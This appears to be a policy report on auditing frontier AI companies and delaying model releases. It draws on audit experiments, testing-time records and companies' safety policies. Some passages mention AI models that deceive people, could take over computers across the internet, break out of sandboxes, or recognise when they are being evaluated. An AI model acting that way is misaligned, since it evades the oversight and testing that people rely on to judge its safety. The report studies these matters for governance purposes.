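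Public money would remove auditors' commercial ties completely and could pay for checks on harms that no customer or insurer cares about. But it would make auditors dependent on politicians, who may want their country's companies to win. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments alone have the expertise and speed for the work. Donors may also have ties to AI companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* alleges that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

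In theory, the best arrangement would combine a compulsory levy, random assignment of auditors, and a public body to check their work. Brundage and colleagues want such an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation. These measures make an honest report more likely but don't oblige the company to act on it, so someone still has to penalise companies that ignore the findings.

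### How much time one company can buy

If only one company delays a model, the delay protects the public until a rival releases something as capable. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, top models in 2026 kept their lead for a median of about seven weeks. Open models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed the best models by about four months.

Suppose the leading company finishes a new model and holds it back. If it waits six weeks, the public will usually go without a better model for all six. If it waits six months, a rival will typically have overtaken it after about seven weeks, and the other 19 weeks will cost the company sales while adding little to the public's wait. A company that isn't in the lead adds almost nothing to that wait by holding a model back, because customers can already get a better one elsewhere.

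Seven weeks may be slightly too high, because a rival only has to match the withheld model, while Epoch's figure measures the time until another model beats the leader. It could also be too low, because withholding the model may slow rivals down too, by giving them less to learn from and less pressure to respond.

For dangerous abilities such as hacking, the four-month figure matters more. After four months, attackers may be able to download a model of similar strength and remove its safeguards, whatever the leading companies do. The nine weeks that Anthropic gave its chosen defenders with Mythos Preview fit within this limit, but nine months, as with GPT-2, would exceed it.

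Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". He says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Six weeks is most of a typical lead. But Amodei also wants "an extra year or two" to make AI safer, and even one year is more than seven times the delay a leading company can usually manage alone. His proposal therefore depends on getting others to slow down as well.

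### The argument over slowing down

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time could not deceive people or carry out attacks with much skill. Studying them would have taught researchers little about such faults. Current models do show these faults, and researchers can learn from them. He also says AI has been advancing much faster since the summer of 2026, because companies use it to build the next generation of AI. After the attack on Hugging Face, he worries that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

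A delay helps only if companies use it to improve safety. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would use it for longer testing, more careful operations and research into how models work internally. A company could instead use the time to make its next model stronger. Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than Amodei is, objects to Anthropic's strategy as a whole. He argues that the company draws others into a race to superintelligence by leading the field to set an example, and that the example it sets is still far from safe enough.

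Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people will die because of a year's delay. He replies that progress would still seem fast. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk it removes. If a year's delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points, it is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would be more than 50 times as bad as losing a year of benefits. Nobody can measure that reduction in risk at present, and people who estimate it differently will disagree about the delay.

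The American government's main objection to slowing down is China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Amodei shares some of this concern. He opposes a pause because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while American companies slow down. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

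Roussel and colleagues' model helps explain why this dispute is so hard to settle. The more a state believes that the winner takes everything, the less room there is for agreement, and Trump's remark expresses that belief in its most extreme form. The model also includes a case called "Subversion", in which the leader pauses while the state behind it races to catch up. The New Indian Express argues that Amodei's plan fits this case and that China would stop racing only if it came to fear a catastrophe more, so it says he should have written more about sharing incident data with Beijing and less about chips. The size of the lead also affects the result in the model, so chip controls might still make a difference, though they could also make trust harder to build. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that China's *Global Times* newspaper called Amodei's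 proposal an attempt to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly.

A developer outside an agreement also gives its members more reason to break it. In the two-company game, suppose a third company releases anyway and takes enough customers to cut the payoff from joint waiting from 8 to 7. The expected penalty must then exceed 3, instead of 2, to keep the other two waiting.

Other critics distrust the companies asking for a slowdown. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The American Conservative expects "pacing" to produce a cartel, because only large, established companies could afford to comply with the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust law "a ruse". Karpf points out that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale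 of shares. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's report that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut AI down.

Amodei can answer part of this criticism. Legislators can exempt small companies, as Illinois does with its audits, and a rule can benefit Anthropic and still reduce the risk. The antitrust objection is harder to dismiss, since companies that agree to release models later are also agreeing to compete less. Askell and colleagues distinguish between agreements on safety and agreements to stop competing, but an agreed delay comes close to being both. If a government set the timetable, competitors would not have to agree on one among themselves.

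Companies' compliance with any timetable also needs to be checked. The New Indian Express compares the problem with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside the companies, where they can see what the computers are doing. This might give American rivals enough confidence in one another to wait, but it can't reassure them about a developer that refuses to let evaluators in.

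## Experiments and field studies of audits and deadlines

Theory predicts that an auditor will go easy on a company that chooses and pays it, and that even an honest report will change little if bad findings have no consequences for the company. Researchers can't easily test this on frontier AI companies, because there are too few to divide into groups and compare. But economists have tested it on polluting factories in India, and other researchers have studied workplace inspections, drug approvals, face-analysis software and automated hiring. Of these studies, only the Indian one assigned auditors at random, and only the last two concern AI products.

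### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified firm to measure their air and water pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. A plant that submitted no audit risked closure.

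In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all considered the audits unreliable. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying an average of 24,000. Some people said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees, or about $200. At these prices, at least some auditors were probably inventing their readings.

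The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, moved a random 233 of them to the new system for the 2009 and 2010 audits, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
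- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well the auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The table shows their main results, converted to approximate percentages.

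| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the auditor | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the repeat | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |
| Share of excessive readings that the auditor passed (at least) | 65% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors passed about two out of three readings that were actually over the limit. Their readings for dust in chimney gases also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, with 73% falling between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the repeat measurements. The new system reduced false passes by about 80%, although some auditors still reported implausibly many readings just under the limit.

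Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Under the new one, their income no longer depended on pleasing the plant and somebody might check their work, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit. Because the same firms reported more truthfully under the new system, better auditors do not explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups, and the average under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower. For one common measure of organic waste in water, a difference of that size is about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the small fall in air pollution could be due to chance. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely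 dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

Only the dirtiest plants seem to have reduced their pollution, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened a plant with closure or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports therefore put mainly the worst polluters at risk of these penalties. If the regulator had never punished anyone, the new system might have made reports honest without reducing pollution.

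Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately. They also warn that the results might weaken over a longer period, for example if the colleges began colluding with the auditors. In each of the two years, about 30% of plants under the new system submitted no audit, much as under the old one, and better auditors can't report on companies that stay out of the scheme.

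The finding about incentives probably applies to AI companies better than the size of the effect does, partly because pollution audits are easier to check than AI evaluations. A second laboratory can measure the same chemical at the same pipe and compare it with a limit in milligrams. Two evaluators may get different results from the same AI model because one wrote better prompts, and the company may have changed the model between tests. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, far more than frontier AI has.

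AI audits would also need a different kind of rechecking, in which a second team repeats a fifth of the tests within every audit, using saved copies of the model and the original settings. In Gujarat, an auditor who falsified ten readings had only about an 11% chance (0.8 to the power of 10) that none would be repeated. An AI auditor may do only one large audit a year, so if the second team instead repeated a random fifth of all audits, a dishonest auditor would have an 80% chance of escaping each year. Repeating tests within every audit would catch invented or selectively reported results, but not an auditor who agreed with the company to leave out the awkward tests.

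### Which factory auditors report more

Multinational brands hire private auditors to check whether the factories that supply them use child labour, block fire exits or underpay workers. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

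In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) investigated what makes auditors report more or fewer problems. One of the world's largest auditing firms gave them its records of 16,795 audits, carried out between 2004 and 2009 at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another, so that lasting differences between factories would not affect the results, and adjusted for other influences such as the size of the audit team.

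| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| At least one auditor had inspected the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The team was all women, compared with all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, compared with all men | 7% more |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more in-house course | 2% more |
| The visit was unannounced | About 3% more, possibly by chance |

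Teams with more years of experience also reported more violations, though each extra year added less. A graduate degree made no clear difference, so audit training mattered more than general education. Audit training teaches skills such as how to spot a falsified payroll. The equivalent for AI would be training to find tests that a company has left out.

The study was observational. The auditing firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes a hidden bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. Nobody repeated the inspections, so the researchers had to infer what the auditors missed from what they reported.

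Who pays has a much smaller effect here than the whole package had in Gujarat. One reason may be that factories that paid usually had little chance to look for a more lenient auditor, since the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and a single firm did all the audits in the data. If so, the 8% measures the effect of payment when factories have little choice of auditor, and letting a company choose its auditor may do more damage than letting it pay. The Illinois law on frontier AI companies allows them to both choose and pay their auditors.

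AI companies and evaluators face a harder choice over whether to use returning auditors. Short and colleagues recommend regular rotation, because people who come back tend to look where they looked before and may grow friendly with the management. But managers at auditing firms told them that sending the same people back is quicker and cheaper. Duflo and colleagues note that financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books and might reasonably stay for several years. An AI evaluator has even more to learn about a company's models, internal tools and records. That knowledge could be worth losing 4% of the findings, especially if a different team repeats part of the work.

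Audits of the same factory also reported fewer violations over time. The second audit found about one fewer than the first, and the fourth about three fewer. Factories may have fixed their faults or learned to hide them, and a count of violations doesn't show which. In a follow-up, *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) wrote that it was still unclear whether companies' codes of conduct and monitoring could raise labour standards, and looked for the conditions under which improvement was more likely. Audits of AI companies raise the same difficulty. If an evaluator finds fewer faults each year, readers need to know whether the company fixed the old ones and whether the evaluator tried any new tests.

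### Arthur Andersen and Boeing

Arthur Andersen lacked independence as Enron's auditor because it also earned consulting fees from the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a body to inspect and fine auditors and restricted the other services they could sell to clients. Duflo and colleagues point out that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission argued for compulsory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. American companies still choose and pay the firms that audit them. The reform therefore relied mostly on checking auditors' work and did much less to reduce their dependence on clients.

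The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were mainly a failure of verification. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the aircraft. During development, Boeing made a piece of flight-control software considerably more powerful, and FAA engineers did not fully review the final version. A single faulty sensor could cause the software to push the nose down, as happened in the crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. Delegation saved the regulator time and drew on the people who knew the aircraft best, but outsiders needed to recheck the parts most critical to safety. Much the same is true of AI companies that do most of their own safety testing.

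### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Honest and competent reviewers may still make mistakes when they are rushed. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on new drugs within a set period. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008), examines whether drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline later had more safety problems than drugs it approved at other times.

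The researchers found that FDA drug approvals bunched up just before the review deadline. Companies more often withdrew these drugs for safety reasons, and the FDA more often added its most serious kind of warning to them. In the original analysis, the odds of a later withdrawal were several times higher, but the margin of error was very wide because safety withdrawals are rare and a few drugs more or less can change the estimate a lot.

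FDA staff replied in the same journal and disputed both the data and the strength of the link. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data but stood by their main conclusion. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues published a longer analysis that again linked approvals just before the deadline to more safety problems.

The deadline may not have caused the problems. The FDA may take longer over drugs that are hard to judge, and those drugs may be more dangerous whenever the agency approves them. Difficulty is probably not the whole explanation, because the comparison group includes drugs that the agency approved after the deadline, and some of those were presumably hard to judge too. But nobody assigned deadlines at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

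Unlike the FDA, which has no product to sell, an AI company loses money if it misses its launch date. This should put its reviewers under more pressure than the FDA's reviewers face from their deadline, though the company sets its own date and can move it. The study doesn't show how much extra time an AI evaluator needs, or that a model would be safer if the company released it a month later.

Rules that give reviewers a fixed period may lead them to rush difficult cases at the end. If an outside evaluator must say yes or no within ten working days, difficult cases will pile up on the tenth day. The seven days that the FRONTIER Act would give a verifier to judge a company's response could have the same effect. A slower release cycle with this kind of deadline only postpones the rush. A safer rule would let the reviewer answer that the evidence is still incomplete, and would hold back the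 product or the disputed feature until the evidence is complete.

### A public audit of face-analysis software

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) audited three commercial products that guess a person's gender from a photograph, and publicly named them as IBM's, Microsoft's and the Chinese product Face++. All three made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) examined whether naming the companies had changed anything. It retested the three products and compared them with software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

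Raji and Buolamwini found that IBM, Microsoft and Face++, the companies named in the audit, all released new versions of their software within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still misclassified 31.37% and 22.50% of darker-skinned women. The company whose error rate fell by 30.4 points must have started at 30.4% or higher, so Amazon was doing about as badly as that company had before the audit.

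Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66%, and Kairos's was 6.60%. A customer who saw only those figures might have thought the software fairly accurate. The fault became obvious when the auditors reported results for each group separately. Evaluators of frontier models also have to choose whether to break down their results, since a low average rate of dangerous answers can hide one subject or language in which the safeguards hardly work.

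The audit may have been less effective than the study suggests, for two reasons. Raji and Buolamwini tested Amazon and Kairos only once, after the publicity, so nobody knows whether those products had also been improving. And companies that knew which photographs the auditors would use could have improved their scores on those photographs more than their performance on the public. The study also covered only five companies, three named and two others. Still, if the audit had no effect, it would be a surprising coincidence that all three named companies improved so much within seven months in the group it had highlighted.

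The companies disclosed nothing new but fixed a fault, which is the second grade on the scale of effects. They could fix it without taking the product off sale, for instance by training the software on more varied photographs, and a more accurate product is easier to sell. The audit therefore gives little evidence of what a company would do if the fix meant giving up a launch.

These results date from 2018 and 2019. Amazon at first disputed the findings, but the companies later went further. In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM gave up general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software, and Microsoft said it would not sell such software to American police departments without a national law. In 2022, Microsoft said it would also retire the feature that guesses gender. These steps limited products, the third grade, but they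 came after two years of campaigning and a national crisis. The audits gave campaigners solid evidence, but it is impossible to say how much that evidence would have achieved alone.

Unlike most evaluators of frontier models, Buolamwini and her colleagues could test the software as ordinary customers and publish their findings without signing a contract that gave the company a say in publication. Black-box access was enough because they wanted to show that a fault existed.

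### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City tried to make audits of AI products compulsory with Local Law 144, which the city council passed in 2021 and the city began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose staff for promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year, publish the results, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The auditor divides the rate at which the tool selects people from each group by the rate for the group it selects most often. The law sets no minimum for this ratio, so an employer can publish results that show a large disparity and still comply.

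*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) examined how many employers complied in practice. The researchers had 155 students look for the audits and notices of 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software falls under the law and need not explain the decision. According to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), the duty to hire an auditor applies to employers that depend solely on AI to screen applicants. A company whose recruiters look over the software's ranking may conclude that it is exempt. The compliance rate would be 50% if the law covered only 36 of the 391 employers, but 6% if it covered 300. Wright and colleagues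 call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or wasn't covered by it.

Other counts also found few audits. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black found results from only five companies, even with tips from lawyers and auditors (*NYC AI Audit Law*). By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had collected 44 audit reports, all the public ones they knew of. The researchers searched in different ways, so the counts don't measure growth precisely, but even the largest count is very small for a city with as many employers as New York.

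The penalties gave employers little reason to publish. The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, but publishing evidence of bias might help a rejected applicant sue the employer for discrimination. Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor who has written a book about hiring algorithms, called the law "absolutely toothless" in an article by SHRM, an association for human resources professionals. She was not surprised by the low numbers, because employers had so much discretion.

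The law also left the auditors' role unclear. *Auditing Work* (2024), a study based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concluded that the law had not created an effective system of audits. It attributed this to vague definitions of both the software and an independent auditor, which left auditors, software vendors and employers to settle what the law meant in practice. Gerchick and colleagues note that even some of the auditors who did the work have argued that the required audits do not fully evaluate a hiring tool. For example, a tool could select men and women at equal rates and still be useless at finding good employees.

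The published reports were meant to help job applicants, but applicants can't be expected to find or use them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the 391-employer study. This also weakens enforcement, because people who never see a notice have little reason to complain that one is missing.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city had enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", criticised how the responsible city department handled complaints, and found that the department's own reviews of employers' compliance were inaccurate. The city already had auditors to check employers and officials to check compliance, but the officials' checks were found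 to be unreliable only when a third body reviewed them, more than two years after enforcement began. DLA Piper expected the criticism to increase pressure for stricter enforcement and advised employers to prepare for it.

The Illinois law on frontier AI avoids the worst of these defects. Computing power and revenue determine which companies need an audit, so a company can't easily avoid one by describing its product differently, and the penalties can be far higher. There are so few frontier companies that a missing report would be obvious. But Illinois officials will have to read the reports, notice when an auditor has been too lenient and be willing to sue. The law does not provide for anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

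## The record of testing times and company promises

Nobody has run an experiment like Gujarat's on frontier AI companies. But the companies publish system cards and safety policies, outside testers write up their work, and release dates are public. These records show roughly how much time outside testers get with a new model and how long companies keep their promises.

### How long outsiders had

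In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it spent testing its models for safety. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some had less than a week. The newspaper's sources thought OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

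OpenAI told the newspaper that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient and that it struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation speeds up tests that already exist, since a computer can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought of yet. Windows Central reported that, according to a person who knew about the GPT-4 tests, they revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. Another source said OpenAI sent out invitations to the launch party for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, before the safety team had run its tests.

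Comparing six months with a few days probably overstates the difference, because the two figures seem to measure different things. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the launch, but its system card does not state how long any of them had the model. Six months may be the length of the whole testing programme, while "days" is how long one team had the model.

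Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the testing times that companies and evaluators have made public. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research and Chen spot-checked it, so a few entries could be wrong. The GPT-5 entry matches METR's own report that METR had access four weeks before the release. The table below gives Chen's entries and adds one for Claude Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic's System Card.

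| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | Recruited from about seven months before; length of access not stated |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | Unnamed groups | "A number of weeks" |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Various experts | About two and a half months for the whole programme |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | METR | 6 days and 12 days |
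| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, starting four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
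| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | Ten working days |

The median testing time in the 11 rows from September 2024 onwards is about eight days, with no steady decline over that period. METR had two to three weeks to test o3, longer than the *Financial Times* account suggests, although other testers may have had less. The long entries from 2023 and 2024 mostly describe whole programmes, so the table can't show how far the time for a single team has fallen since then.

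Most teams in the record had less time than the field's own guidance recommends. Under the EU Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, the evaluators' standard, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. Of the 11 later rows, only GPT-5's testing could have met that figure. METR received its first version of the model on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 business days before the launch, and spent three weeks on the evaluation.

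A short testing window can prevent an evaluator from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that designing the necessary experiments would take a long time. Anthropic still released the model on 5 February, though to its credit it disclosed in the system card that Apollo had made no formal assessment.

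### What a count of days leaves out

Chen lists only models for which somebody published the length of testing, which can bias the list in either direction. Evaluators have a reason to mention a short window, because it excuses the gaps in their work. Suppose ten models get four weeks of outside testing and ten get one week, and evaluators publish the figure for eight of the one-week models but only two of the others. Then 80% of the listed windows would be short, when the true share is half. But a developer that allows no outside testing never appears in the list, which makes the industry look more careful than it is.

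Eight of Chen's 13 entries concern OpenAI, four concern Anthropic and one concerns Google. Meta and xAI do not appear. OpenAI drew most of the criticism for rushed testing, but it also has the most figures on record, so a ranking based on these figures would partly penalize companies for disclosing more.

How much a day of testing reveals also depends on the tester's access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, another version without the usual safeguards, and the model's unedited chain of thought. In 2023, METR tested GPT-4 without seeing the final version, so a week of testing in 2026 might reveal more than a month did then. OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve METR's 2026 account before publication.

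More capable models also take longer to test. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR in which a model may spend weeks rebuilding a large program from scratch. One such run could take longer than the median window in the table.

Models increasingly recognise tests, too. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. OpenAI found more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Extra days of testing won't help much if evaluators use them to repeat tests that the model can identify.

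Even when auditors have plenty of time, they may test a different model from the one released. Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released version, so the test would tend to overstate the risk from that ability rather than understate it.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

Outside testing was among eight commitments that 15 AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Apple made the same commitments in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how far the 16 companies had kept them by the end of 2024.

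The commitments were vague, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording where they could. One question was whether the company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and another was whether it has a programme to detect insider threats. A company scored a point only if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

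The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing covered every kind of risk named in the commitments.

Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where 11 of them scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Their results for individual companies fit the lower figure, since three companies met two of the three requirements and two others apparently met one each, for a total of eight points out of 48.

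A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements secret. But at least one company disclosed something about meeting each requirement on weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves.

Some of the high scores also mean little. The average for labelling AI-generated images and sound was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models received the points automatically. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other conduct worked against it. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children through a partnership with a charity, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

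It's also unclear from the scores whether the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the good performance came from things companies were already doing before they signed.

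The researchers recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they have done about it and what they would have done without it. If the six signatories of the White House Accord followed this advice, their reports would appear by the end of March 2027.

### Promises that companies rewrote

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it before it falls due. Anthropic published the first version of its frontier safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The purpose was to decide, before there was a finished model to sell, which signs of danger would call for the next set of safeguards.

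Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy then in force did not define ASL-4, which Anthropic had promised to do. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests meant to show that a model was nearing the threshold, and that these were still missing.

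Anthropic had replaced its earlier rule seven months before May 2025, so it did not break the rule that applied that month. It disclosed the change in a marked-up document linked from its page of past versions, but not in the main list of changes. Its spokesperson rejected the idea that the company could change the policy whenever it liked. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose any change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. Anthropic designed these structures, and none of the people involved had to consult an outsider.

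The same episode also offers evidence in Anthropic's favour. The company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, although it was not certain the model needed them. The safeguards included filters that block some requests about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so Anthropic accepted limits on its product that it could have argued were unnecessary.

In February 2026 Anthropic went much further and rewrote the whole policy. Two months earlier, METR had counted the previous version among eight policies that set conditions for halting development. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of adequate safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest safeguards would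 set the pace, and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI presented this as a way to respond to changes in the field. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, to check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

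Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the same update dropped mass manipulation and disinformation from the critical risks the framework tracks. OpenAI said it would instead address this risk through its rules for users and by monitoring how people used its models.

Both companies' reasons have some merit. If a dangerous ability is already on sale elsewhere, withholding it protects few people, and game theory predicts that a company will wait only when it expects its rivals to wait too. A conditional promise is also more honest than an absolute one that the company would abandon under pressure. But these conditions can spread carelessness from one company to the next. Suppose a third developer releases a strong model with poor safeguards. Without breaking their written policies, OpenAI may then relax its own requirements, and Anthropic may conclude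 that it has no significant lead and need not pause.

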